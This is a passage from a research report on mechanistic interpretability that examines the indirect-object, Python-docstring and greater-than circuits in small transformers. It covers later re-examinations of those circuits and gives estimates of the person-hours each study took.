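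The researchers fixed this by switching to the sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately for each of their 15 sentence templates, because the fifth word, for example, might be a verb in one template and a name in another. To keep positions aligned, they used only names, places and objects that GPT-2 represents as single tokens. They had to recompute the faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores, which they had measured using the faulty averages. There is no record of how long the mistake went unnoticed. It is easy to make because the faulty method produces plausible numbers and no error message.

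After finding three name movers, heads that copy the right name to the output, the researchers removed all three at once to see whether they had missed any others. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. The negative name movers also lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

Removing the name movers does little damage, so the usual ablation test would wrongly suggest that they hardly matter. The researchers had to search again for heads that affect the output, with the name movers removed, and interpret a new group. Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. The researchers admitted that the choice of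 eight was arbitrary. They took every head not already in another class whose effect exceeded 2%, and said that a slightly different selection would hardly change the circuit's behaviour.

The researchers suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity. That explanation now looks incomplete. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda's recorded discussion with three of the researchers, Conmy mentioned signs of backup heads in GPT-Neo, which was apparently trained without dropout. A commenter on the *Walkthrough* post reported that removing three of GPT-Neo's induction heads slightly improves its predictions, but makes them worse if a fourth head has already been removed. Heads may therefore commonly compensate for one another, though less strongly in models without dropout, and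 anyone analysing a circuit by ablation should expect this.

The researchers could see redundancy once they knew to look for it, but they had more trouble with behaviour spread over many components. They never explained why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", because many parts of the model each seemed to contribute a little. In a companion post published on 28 October 2022, Variengien and the others wrote that they suspected most behaviours of language models are spread out in this way.

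They also left the MLP layers largely unexplained. Ablating the first MLP layer makes the model assign a higher logit to "John" instead. Ablating any other MLP layer alone has little effect, but ablating the other 11 together brings the logit difference down to −1.1, so at least some of them must be essential. The circuit leaves every MLP layer running normally, so half of the model was outside the analysis. Including it would have made the work longer by an unknown amount.

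Even the heads that the researchers understood may work differently from one sentence to another. The logit difference varied between sentences by about 40% of its average, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. They thought each template might use a slightly different circuit, and that the published circuit might be the one most active on average. Other words might matter too. If John gives away a bone, for example, "a dog" is a plausible recipient, and the model may have components that respond to this.

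Peer review added another round of work. ICLR's programme chairs accepted the paper but asked for a stronger and more critical discussion of its limitations, and for changes throughout the text to justify its claims or tone them down. One reviewer objected to how the researchers defined the task and questioned their use of an average logit difference, which can hide errors on individual sentences. A researcher who helped with the replies later called these criticisms correct.

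### Later checks on the circuit

Variengien's causal-scrubbing tests, mentioned earlier, put numbers on how much the published explanation leaves out. The substituted material came from sentences with the same template but different names, and Variengien ran two versions:

| Version | What keeps its normal input | Logit difference kept | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The circuit's heads, and all MLP layers along its paths | 1.85 ± 2.13 | 50% ± 57 |
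| Second | Only direct connections between the circuit's heads, with freer input where the circuit begins | 0.83 ± 2.13 | 22% ± 64 |

The first version is closer to what the paper claimed, because the researchers treated the MLP layers as black boxes. Still, 50% is far below the 87% they reported for faithfulness. Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. Replacing an output with one from another sentence does more damage than replacing it with an average. Causal scrubbing also tests each path separately, while the faithfulness test lets a head in the circuit receive correct information through paths that the explanation doesn't include.

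The figures after the ± signs show how much individual sentences varied. Variengien used 100 sentences, so the averages are uncertain by only about 0.2, and the difference between the two versions is real. However, the explanation is unreliable for single sentences. If the values follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher probability in about a fifth of sentences in the first version and a third in the second, compared with under 1% for GPT-2 small.

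Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. Many more paths contribute to the behaviour, and there seemed to be no short way to describe them. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the name study, recalled that in late 2022 causal scrubbing gave unimpressive scores for a variety of published explanations, which helped turn Redwood away from this kind of research. Shlegeris thought the name study had been useful partly because it showed that circuits are less tidy than people had hoped. Greenblatt warned that an experiment can correctly identify one mechanism behind a behaviour while many small ones account for the rest, a description that fits the name circuit well.

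According to the explanation, the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one. This led to a useful prediction that repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues took sentences in which John gives Mary something and added a remark about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where he gives it. A reader still knows that Mary gets the gift, because John is giving it.

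| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the giver | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The middle row rules out that any extra sentence would have the same effect. These results are good evidence that GPT-2 small relies on repetition and not on who is giving something to whom, but they are weaker evidence for the details of the circuit. The researchers conceded that someone could have found the same weakness by trial and error, and they did not fully understand what happens inside the model on these sentences. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the published circuit doesn't cover. The model still chose the right name more than three-quarters of the time, so it must also use some other source of information.

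Later studies found that the circuit was both more general and less accurate than the original paper had shown. Wang and colleagues had briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and found that some of the heads affecting its output did not attend to the names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) still reproduced the circuit there, and found that much of it also serves a different task, in which the model has to name the colour of an object. Intervening on the shared part raised the model's accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. However, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit fails to match GPT-2 small even on ordinary inputs not designed to break it.

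The circuit might not apply to other models of the same size either. Conmy told Nanda that GPT-Neo does the task through a sequence of MLP layers, the components that Wang and colleagues had left out. If so, an analyst who started from the GPT-2 circuit would have to redo most of the work.

### Who did the work, and for how long

The study has five authors. Shlegeris credits the idea to Rowan Wang (listed as Kevin Wang on the title page) and describes their own contribution as urging the group to find "the biggest circuit ever". Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, advised Redwood part time. Wang, Variengien and Conmy, who later answered Nanda's questions about the study, therefore probably did most of the daily work. No published account gives the study's start date or how long it took.

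The only task with a stated duration is the search for confusing sentences, which one author found after thinking for an hour. This was a very small part of the work, and it came after the researchers understood the circuit.

Variengien spent at most three person-months, or 480 hours, on the work before the companion post appeared on 28 October 2022. Variengien had joined Redwood as an intern that August, and the post already describes all 26 heads. Only years are available for Conmy, who finished a Cambridge mathematics degree and started at Redwood in 2022. Cambridge's final examinations are in early summer, so Conmy probably did not start before July, which would mean up to four months. There is no starting date for Wang, who had the idea and could have been exploring it well before the others arrived.

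Any total is therefore an estimate. The lower estimate below assumes that three people worked full time for two months and that the two senior researchers, Shlegeris and Steinhardt, each gave 5% of their time. The upper estimate assumes that all three worked full time, with Wang starting in May and the other two as early as their dates plausibly allow, and that Shlegeris and Steinhardt each gave 10% of their time for six months.

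| Person-months up to the end of October 2022 | Lower case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | 2 | 6 |
| Variengien | 2 | 3 |
| Conmy | 2 | 4 |
| Shlegeris and Steinhardt together | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| Hours | about 1,000 | about 2,300 |

A range of 6 to 14 person-months seems reasonable, but the total could lie outside it. The biggest uncertainty is when Wang started, and each additional month of full-time work would add 160 hours. The total could also be lower, because interns often have several projects at once. If all three spent only half their time on this one for two months, the total would be a little over three person-months.

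The estimate leaves out some work by other people. Nanda had written EasyTransformer, the software library that the group used and added features to. The methods for recognising induction heads came from Anthropic, and eleven people who were not authors commented on the paper. The estimate also excludes everything after October 2022, including the replies to reviewers, the rewriting, and Variengien's causal-scrubbing tests, for which there are no published hours.

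## Docstring completion in a four-layer attention-only model

Wang and colleagues had to leave the MLP layers, which are half of GPT-2 small, out of their explanation of how the model chooses names. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) avoided this gap in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* by choosing a small model without MLP layers. They studied how it fills in the documentation of computer code. They worked in a training programme with published dates and hours, so we can put tighter limits on how much time they spent than in the two earlier cases.

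### The task and the altered prompts

A Python function begins with a line that gives its name and its arguments, the inputs it takes. Below that line, programmers often write a docstring, a short description of the function. One common style has a line for each argument, starting with ":param" and the argument's name, in the same order as the definition. If the definition lists *load*, *size*, *files* and *last*, and the docstring has covered *load* and *size*, the next name should be *files*. The model predicts the right name in about 75% of such cases, even when the names are random words.

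Nanda had trained the model and published it with a series of similar ones. Inspired by a list of open problems that Nanda had also published, Heimersheim and Janiak looked for passages of code that this four-layer model predicted much better than a three-layer one. Docstrings were the clearest example they found. The difference between the two models was probably a coincidence, since the circuit seems to need only three steps in sequence, and three-layer models with MLP layers could also do the task. Nanda suggested that the three-layer attention-only model might have had too little capacity or too little training on code.

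The model could find the next name in at least three ways:

- *Docstring induction.* Find the last documented name, *size*, in the definition and predict the name after it.
- *Line counting.* On the third line of the docstring, predict the third name in the definition.
- *Exclusion.* Discard the names that have already occurred twice and predict the earliest one left, much as GPT-2 small does with people's names.

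All three give *files*. Heimersheim and Janiak were quite certain that the model uses both docstring induction and line counting to some degree, although either would be enough, and they did not investigate why it has both. To study docstring induction alone, they added filler names to the definition, for example:

```
def port(oil, lemon, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
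    :param
```

Line counting now gives *load* and exclusion gives *oil*, so only docstring induction still leads to *files*. The altered prompts are also harder for the model. It chose the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, and the average logit difference was only 0.5. Heimersheim and Janiak measured this difference between the right name and the highest-scoring wrong argument name, so the right name was typically about 1.65 times as probable as that wrong one. The average in the GPT-2 study was much higher, at 3.56, but that study compared the right name with a single wrong name.

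### Following the information through the heads

Heimersheim and Janiak used activation patching with three corrupted versions of each prompt, each lacking one piece of information. They first overwrote the residual stream of a normal run, one layer and position at a time, to see where the model kept that information. They then overwrote each head's output at each position to find which head had moved it.

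Heimersheim and Janiak replaced *files*, the correct answer, with a random word in the definition. Until the last layer, the model relied on the position of *files* for the answer. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then copied it to the final "param", where the model makes its prediction. Both heads attend to all the argument names in the definition, but about twice as much to the right one. They called these heads argument movers, and the heads resemble the name movers in GPT-2 small.

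The researchers also corrupted the earlier names in the definition, replacing *load* and *size* there but leaving the docstring alone. *Load* hardly mattered. In layer 1, head 1.4 moved information about *size* to the comma after it, and in layer 2, head 2.0 moved that information on to the position of *files*. The position of *files* therefore held the information that *size* came before it. The researchers called both heads fuzzy previous-token heads because they attend to the last few tokens and not strictly to the previous one.

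The researchers replaced *load* and *size* in the docstring but left the function definition alone. Again, only *size* mattered. Head 1.4 copied it to the final "param", this time by induction, because *size* followed the previous "param".

The final "param" now holds information about *size*, and so does the position of *files* in the definition. The argument movers use this match to attend to *files* and copy that name to the output.

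None of the three corruptions could reveal every head involved. Induction needs an earlier head to mark *size* as the word after "param", and that head's output depends on "param", which stayed the same in all three. Heimersheim and Janiak ran another patching experiment that replaced "param" and looked through the attention patterns in layer 0. They settled on head 0.2, with less confidence than for the others. Their circuit has eight heads:

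| Head | Function in the circuit |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Marks the word after "param" |
| 0.4 | Supplies information about position |
| 0.5 | Transforms the vector of the current token |
| 1.2 | Reduces the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring |
| 1.4 | Copies *size* to the comma after it and to the final "param" |
| 2.0 | Copies information about *size* from the comma to *files* |
| 3.0, 3.6 | Copy the answer to the output |

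### How much the eight heads explain

As a final check, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from corrupted prompts and counted how often the model still predicted the right name.

| Heads left working normally | Right name chosen |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 17% |
| The eight heads of the circuit | 42% |
| The eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight and 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
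| All heads (full model) | 56% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads account for 25 of the 39 percentage points by which the full model beats chance, or 64%. But the full model's score is a poor upper bound, since the model reaches 72% with two of its heads removed. Measured against that score, the circuit's share is 45%, which may be why the researchers wrote that it recovers "up to half" of the model's performance.

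With three more heads, the circuit does slightly better than the full model. It may still be missing useful heads, because it also leaves out the two harmful ones, and the gain from that can hide the loss. The researchers understood the three added heads poorly. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seemed to matter only when most of the model was switched off, and the researchers could not explain what 0.1 does. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which tests software for finding circuits, uses the eight-head version, which scores 42%, as the manual result to compare against.

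The percentages are also rough. Heimersheim and Janiak used 50 prompts in their experiments, and their five measured scores are all even numbers, which is consistent with the final check also using 50. If so, each score is uncertain by about seven percentage points, and 56% and 58% differ by only one prompt.

Heimersheim and Janiak tested only the list of heads, not the connections between them, and left causal scrubbing for later. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined this circuit and two others and found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on the ablation method. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same method. According to *Docstring official*, the notes to a program that rebuilds the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak did not specify some of the token positions, so the program includes every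 position that might be relevant. Omitting these details saved the original researchers time, but anyone repeating the analysis has to fill them in.

### Where the analysis was slow

Heimersheim and Janiak give no hours for any step, but their post and the comments below it describe several detours.

Head 1.4 took extra work because it does two jobs. To find out what makes it switch between them, the researchers wrote short artificial prompts in which the same token appears before and after three random words. If the repeated token was "param", or a new line with six spaces, the head behaved like an induction head and attended to the word after the first occurrence. If it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words the head was inactive, meaning it attended to the marker at the start of the text. These results suggested that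 the current token decides the behaviour, but when the third word was an equals sign, the head did induction on a comma as well. The researchers guessed that this helps with default values such as "size=None", but they never found out how the head switches.

The same head also attends much more to *size* in the docstring than to *load*, which was puzzling because both follow "param" and simple induction would treat them alike. The researchers tested the obvious explanation, that the head uses position information in the original token vectors to prefer the more recent name. They swapped that information between the two names, and little changed. They also tried swapping it for the whole line and allowing for position information that might have leaked through the heads in layer 0, with similar results.

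The information came instead from the causal mask, the rule that a head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones. Head 0.4 gives roughly the same score to every token it can attend to, so when n tokens are available, each gets about 1/n of its attention. A later head can use that share to estimate how far into the text a token is. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at *load* and *size*, head 1.4's preference reversed. Nanda had seen something similar in a model trained without position information in its token vectors, but Heimersheim and Janiak still had to rule out the ordinary explanation first.

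At one point the researchers corrupted "param" by replacing it with "arg", which seemed equivalent. But the model treats "param" specially, and head 0.2 attends differently when it is present, so the replacement changed more than they intended and the result confused them. "Self", which appears in many Python definitions, is another special case. Like the faulty averages in the GPT-2 study, this kind of error produces results that look normal.

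Some heads looked important but did little of interest. Head 0.5 appeared in most of the patching results, and corrupting it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1. But forcing it to attend only to the current token lowered the logit difference by less than 0.1, so nearly all it does is convert each token's vector into another form that later heads use. For head 1.2, the researchers traced an effect through a second head's attention pattern to explain changes of 0.2 or less in the logit difference, and devised a new measure of how strongly one head affects another to do so.

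Heimersheim and Janiak also ran more experiments than they published. Patching corrupted outputs into a normal run can give a different answer from patching normal outputs into a corrupted one. If the model needs both of two heads, damaging one in a normal run reveals its importance, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one reveals its importance, but damaging only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Janiak therefore ran almost everything in both directions and published the versions that contained all the information.

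### The follow-up on head 1.4

The researchers ended their post with a list of unfinished leads, including four heads they could not explain, similar circuits in other models, and how head 1.4 switches between its functions. Researchers in the same training programme returned to head 1.4 in a follow-up published in November 2023. They ran the model on 5,000 texts from its training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention patterns, each showing how the head distributes its attention from one position in a text. A program then assigned a row to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention.

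The head most often attended to the last few tokens, and the next most common behaviour was inactivity. Many rows fitted none of the definitions, including about 87% of those for two common kinds of indented new line. The researchers read examples and found that the head often attends from one indented line to an earlier line with a bigger indentation. The docstring task had not revealed this third function.

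They then wrote prompts for each of the three behaviours and forced the head to attend only to the start of the text at the relevant position:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, normal → ablated | Average probability of right token, normal → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
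| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

All three behaviours matter to the model's predictions, at least on prompts designed to bring them out. But even in this second project, the researchers made no meaningful progress on how one head implements all three, the question the original post had left open. A program can classify millions of attention patterns, but someone had to define the categories. The result also limits what the docstring analysis shows about head 1.4, because the head's two labels hold for one type of prompt.

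### Two months in Berkeley

Heimersheim and Janiak worked under Nanda in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The cohort's announcement, *SERI MATS Program* (2022), sets out six weeks of online training from 7 November 2022, at 10 to 20 hours a week, followed by eight weeks of research in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023, at 40 hours a week. Some participants could stay on for another two months. The docstring post was online by 16 March 2023, when another post linked to it.

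Neither researcher has published a start date or a number of hours, so the programme's schedule has to serve as the limit:

| Period counted | Hours for both researchers | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley phase only | 640 | 4 |
| Online training and Berkeley phase | 760 to 880 | 4.75 to 5.5 |
| The same, plus full-time work until 16 March | up to 1,120 | up to 7 |

The *bounded* figure is therefore at most 7 person-months, assuming they kept to the scheduled hours and did not start before the programme. The Berkeley phase alone is a more realistic limit, because they probably spent most of the online phase learning. Nanda said in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that participants spend much of the first month working through an introductory guide.

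Even in Berkeley, the two did not spend all their time on the circuit. The announcement listed seminars and workshops two or three times a week, and MATS's page on the cohort, *winter 2023*, also lists study groups and weekly talks. Heimersheim wrote a tutorial in the same period, *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which was out by 27 January. If the two spent between half and all of the Berkeley phase on the circuit, it took an *estimated* 2 to 4 person-months, or 320 to 640 hours. The figure would be lower if either of them had one of the programme's part-time places for people with other commitments.

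### What the model, the library and the mentor saved

The researchers started with a trained model, which saved them the work of building one and made the analysis easier. Heimersheim's tutorial shows why a small model helps. GPT-2 small spreads the work of completing a person's surname over several layers, which Heimersheim considers typical of a model much larger than its task needs. The movement of information is much clearer in a two-layer model. The surname reaches the end of the text in one step, in the second layer, and the first name gets there in two steps, one in each layer.

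The researchers also had TransformerLens, the later version of the EasyTransformer library from the GPT-2 study. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because the public tools frustrated him. Its documentation, *Transformer Lens*, describes its purpose as keeping the time between an idea for an experiment and its result as short as possible. With it, a researcher can load a model in one line, store nearly all its internal values in another, and patch every layer and position with a short loop. The tutorial requires fewer than 50 lines of code and a free online account. According to the tutorial, a reader who knows basic Python and how transformers work can learn the practical methods in a weekend.

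That weekend is the time needed to learn the tools and is a poor guide to how long it takes to analyse an unexplained circuit. TransformerLens made each patching experiment quick, but Heimersheim and Janiak still had to choose the corruptions, notice that "arg" was a bad substitute and think of the causal mask. They nevertheless wrote that the project would have been impossible without the library. They also relied on Olah's PySvelte.

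Nanda's supervision probably took about 16 hours over the Berkeley phase, or 2.5% of the two researchers' scheduled time, based on the estimate Nanda gave in the interview of about two hours a week per project. Those hours were worth more than their small share of the time because Nanda knew which problems were promising and which experiments to try, and had already worked on induction heads. Five other people, including Conmy, commented on the research or the draft.

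Whether to count this labour depends on what the figure is for. An estimate of the time needed for one more circuit of the same kind should include the mentor's hours, because every new project needs them again, but not the work on the library and the model, which already exist. Adding Nanda's 16 hours raises the estimate only to between 336 and 656 hours. An estimate of the time it took to reach the point where two newcomers could do this in a few months has to include a share of the time spent on the tools, as with Anthropic's framework. Nobody has published how long TransformerLens took to write, so that share is unknown. The same applies to what the researchers already knew when they started, such as how to recognise the types of head that Anthropic's and Redwood's researchers had described.

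## Greater-than comparison in GPT-2 small and the one-month research programme

Neither the name study nor the docstring study had explained any MLP layers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how the model completes a range of years, a task that turned out to rely mostly on MLP layers. Two of the three worked on it during REMIX, a month-long programme in which Redwood Research tried to get many people analysing circuits at once. The programme is also relevant to how much unpublished work lies behind each published circuit.

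### The task and its metrics

Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small favours "18", "19" and larger numbers over "17" and smaller ones. This example comes from Conmy and colleagues. The original prompts were slightly longer, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense.

The researchers generated prompts from this template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "siege" and "voyage". GPT-2's tokenizer encodes a common year such as 1700 as a single token and a rarer one such as 1732 as "17" followed by "32". Ordinary tokenized text therefore never contains "17" followed by "00", and it would be unfair to expect the model to give that answer. For this reason, the researchers excluded all single-token years. They also left out the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that every prompt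 had at least one right and one wrong answer.

The logit difference used for names compares one right answer with one wrong one, but here dozens of answers can be right. Hanna and colleagues added up probabilities instead. If s is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit ending y, then

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > s) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ s)

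This score ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. If nearly all its probability falls on two-digit years, about 91% goes to valid endings. The most probable ending was always valid.

A model that always answered "99" would score perfectly on the first metric without using the start year. To check for this, the researchers added a second metric, cutoff sharpness, which is p(s + 1) − p(s − 1). It is positive only if the model gives the year just after the start more probability than the year just before it. GPT-2 small scored 6.0%. Its probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because the model has learned how long wars and voyages usually last.

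The researchers made the altered prompts by replacing the last two digits of the start year with "01". A component that normally raises the scores of years after 32 will then raise those of years after 01, including many wrong ones. The two prompts have the same length and differ by one token, which made the design much simpler than the three-name sentences in the name study. But the heads that read the start year attend to it unusually weakly when it is 01, so the altered prompts change where the heads attend as well as what they copy.

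### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to test all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers for direct effects on the logits at the last position. The last four MLP layers (8 to 11) and attention head 9.1 mattered most.

An MLP layer can't read earlier positions, so some attention head must first bring the start year to the end of the sentence. The researchers therefore repeated the search for each of the four MLP layers, starting with the last, to find the components that act through it. Layers 11 and 10 depended mainly on the MLP layers before them. Layer 9 also used head 9.1, and layer 8 used six other heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11). The main circuit has seven heads and four MLP layers, and the researchers found it with five searches.

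The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. To see what they copy, the researchers multiplied each head's output by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final vector into logits, a technique called the logit lens. Each head raised the start year's logit more than any other token's. The logit lens also showed that MLP layers 9 and 10 raised the logits of the years after the start year. Layer 11 did so for roughly the first 50 of those years, and layer 8 showed no such pattern.

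To explain layer 8, the researchers separated each layer's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later MLP layers:

| MLP layer | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLP layers patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | not reported | no later layer |

Layer 8 mostly prepares information for the other three, which carry out the comparison between them.

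The researchers then fed the normal prompts through the circuit's paths and the "01" prompts through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's (the rounded figures give 89.0%). When they did the reverse and fed the "01" prompts only through the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. The circuit is therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for the task.

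The greater-than circuit's score is close to the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for names, but the two are hard to compare. Patching in outputs from another prompt, as this test does, is harsher than patching in averages. But the greater-than circuit includes four whole MLP layers, a third of the model's MLP neurons, so it leaves out less of the model. The researchers also skipped the searches for completeness and minimality that had led Wang's group to double the size of their circuit.

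The researchers traced the heads' inputs in an appendix. MLP layers 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 process the start year at its original position before the later heads copy it. This longer circuit kept 98.3% of the shorter one's score. The researchers did not investigate what determines the later heads' queries, which continued to receive normal input.

### Inside one MLP layer

Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct effect of each neuron in layer 10 separately and found that most contributed almost nothing to the task.

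They then looked at the neurons that mattered most. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and its activation determines only how much of that vector it adds. Its contribution to the score of end year y after start year s is

aₙ(s) × uₙ(y)

where aₙ(s) is the activation of neuron n and uₙ(y) is the neuron's fixed effect on the logit of y. A single neuron can't compute greater-than, because the cutoff has to move with the start year and the pattern uₙ never changes shape.

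Several neurons together can compute greater-than. Suppose one neuron favours years above 30 when the start year is above 25, and another favours years above 60 when the start year is above 55. Their sum has a cutoff that moves from 30 to 60 as the start year increases. With enough neurons, the steps become small. The real neurons are less tidy. For example, the fourth most important always favours later years, and the third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50. The ten most important neurons together gave an imperfect version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

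Even so, the researchers wrote that they had no conclusive answer to how the MLP layers make the comparison. One promising lead was that the start years lay along a curve in numerical order when they reduced the MLP layers' input to two dimensions. But removing those dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. A more thorough method, which removed all the information about the year that a linear function could extract from the heads' output, lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The model apparently doesn't need the numerical order for most of the task.

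### Related prompts

A circuit found with one template might work only for that template, so Hanna and colleagues tried others. In the table, YY stands for the varying digits of the last year given.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small predicts | Role of the greater-than circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Started in 17YY and ended in 17… | Later years, correctly | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
| Costs from 17YY to 17… dollars | Larger numbers, correctly | Recovers 88.9% |
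| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17… | Larger numbers, correctly | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with MLP layer 7 and two more heads |
| Ended in 17YY and started in 17… | Later years, wrongly | Same circuit |
| Lasted from 7YY BC to 7… | Larger numbers, wrongly | Same circuit |
| 17YY is smaller than 17… | YY itself, wrongly | Other components |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16… | Numbers on both sides of YY | Other components |

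The circuit generalises beyond its template to prices and lists. But the model also uses the circuit in some cases that call for the opposite behaviour, and doesn't use it for "is smaller than", where the circuit would give a right answer. The researchers placed the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and real arithmetic. The MLP layers could contain something like a lookup table of which years follow which, and the model detects, imperfectly, when to use it.

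These tests also added work. For the list of increasing numbers, the researchers had to repeat the path patching to find the missing parts, and for several failed prompts they had to show that other components were responsible. Their advice to others suggests how far the method can go with this much work. They recommended tasks with clear right and wrong answers that the model can give in a single step, and normal and altered prompts that differ by only one or two tokens. They warned that on more complex tasks the model might use a different circuit for each question.

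### Goodfire's re-examination with learned features

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, later returned to the task with a different unit of analysis. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. This second network learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder had 589,824 features, 16 times the number of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small.

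The researchers gave the model one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and ranked the features by their influence on its ten most probable answers. They then varied the start year to see which end years each feature raised or lowered.

The most influential group of features favoured larger numbers, which agrees with the original analysis. In ordinary text, some of these features were active just before the largest number in a series, including series of prices and percentages. One also responded to a date in Roman numerals. This fits the earlier finding that the circuit works for prices as well as years.

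Other features had no clear counterpart among the neurons that Hanna and colleagues described. One promotes even endings and suppresses odd ones when the start year is odd. In ordinary text, this feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Another favours multiples of five, and a third favours numbers ending in 2 after some numbers ending in 1. If these features reflect what the model does, it does more than compare two numbers when it completes a range of years. The original metric could not have shown this because it treats all valid years alike.

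Goodfire also found a messier circuit than the original one. Some features work only for a narrow range of start years, and one affects the answer only when the start year is 11. This looks more like a list of special cases than a general comparison. One fairly influential feature favours small numbers. However, the researchers had selected all the features using a prompt whose start year was 11, so they were likely to find features specialised for 11. They suggested that combining results from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

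The evidence is also weaker than the evidence from path patching. The Goodfire researchers calculated each feature's influence without switching features off to check the effect on the model. For several features, the calculated effect on end years did not match the text in which the feature was most active, and the researchers could not explain why.

Goodfire's researchers described the original interventions as "labor-intensive" and wrote that their own method finds structure "out of the box". Their method avoids the need to design separate experiments for each component. But someone had to train the transcoder, which can be reused for other tasks, and people still chose the clearest features by hand and worked out what those features meant. The researchers don't report how many hours either step took. They also already knew the answer when they started, as did Conmy and colleagues when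 their software recovered part of the same circuit.

### What REMIX was designed to do

REMIX stands for Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. Redwood Research invited applications in October 2022 and expected to accept 30 to 50 people. They would come to Berkeley for at least a month, in December, January or both, and Redwood would pay them and cover their housing and travel. Applicants needed to know Python and linear algebra but did not need interpretability experience. Some participants would arrive early and stay for about two months to lead teams.

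The first week was for training, with a prepared curriculum and programming in pairs:

| Day | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to read and change a model's internal values |
| Tuesday | Reproduce results on induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Test explanations of those heads with causal scrubbing |
| Thursday | Reproduce results on a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced |
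| Friday | Reproduce some of the results on indirect-object identification |

Newcomers had the prompts, code and answers, and were supposed to repeat in a day parts of analyses that had originally taken months. After the first week, participants would work in small groups on new behaviours. They would also spend some of that time presenting their findings and criticising those of others, so someone who stayed for four weeks had at most three weeks, or 120 hours, for original research.

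Redwood had three reasons for thinking this could be enough. Its researchers had recently explained several behaviours and believed their method was repeatable. They had a library for running complicated interventions that would be slow and error-prone with other tools. They also had causal scrubbing, which they hoped would solve quality control by letting a few experienced people review the work of many. There had previously been no common standard for judging explanations, and without one they expected a large group of new researchers to produce unreliable results. Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research in the programme.

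The plan assumed that testing explanations was the main bottleneck, but a Redwood researcher quoted in the same announcement pointed instead to the difficulty of finding a suitable test. The researcher said that guessing what a part of a model does is often easy, but that a careless test can reject a guess that is partly right. Causal scrubbing makes it easier to run a test, but someone still has to state the explanation precisely enough to be tested. The published greater-than analysis relies on path patching and reports no causal-scrubbing score.

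Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that they were already much more pessimistic about this kind of research before REMIX, and Shlegeris said he changed his mind in an important way during a week's break in a bootcamp around December 2022. Their pessimism may have reduced support for turning unfinished projects into papers, though neither said so.
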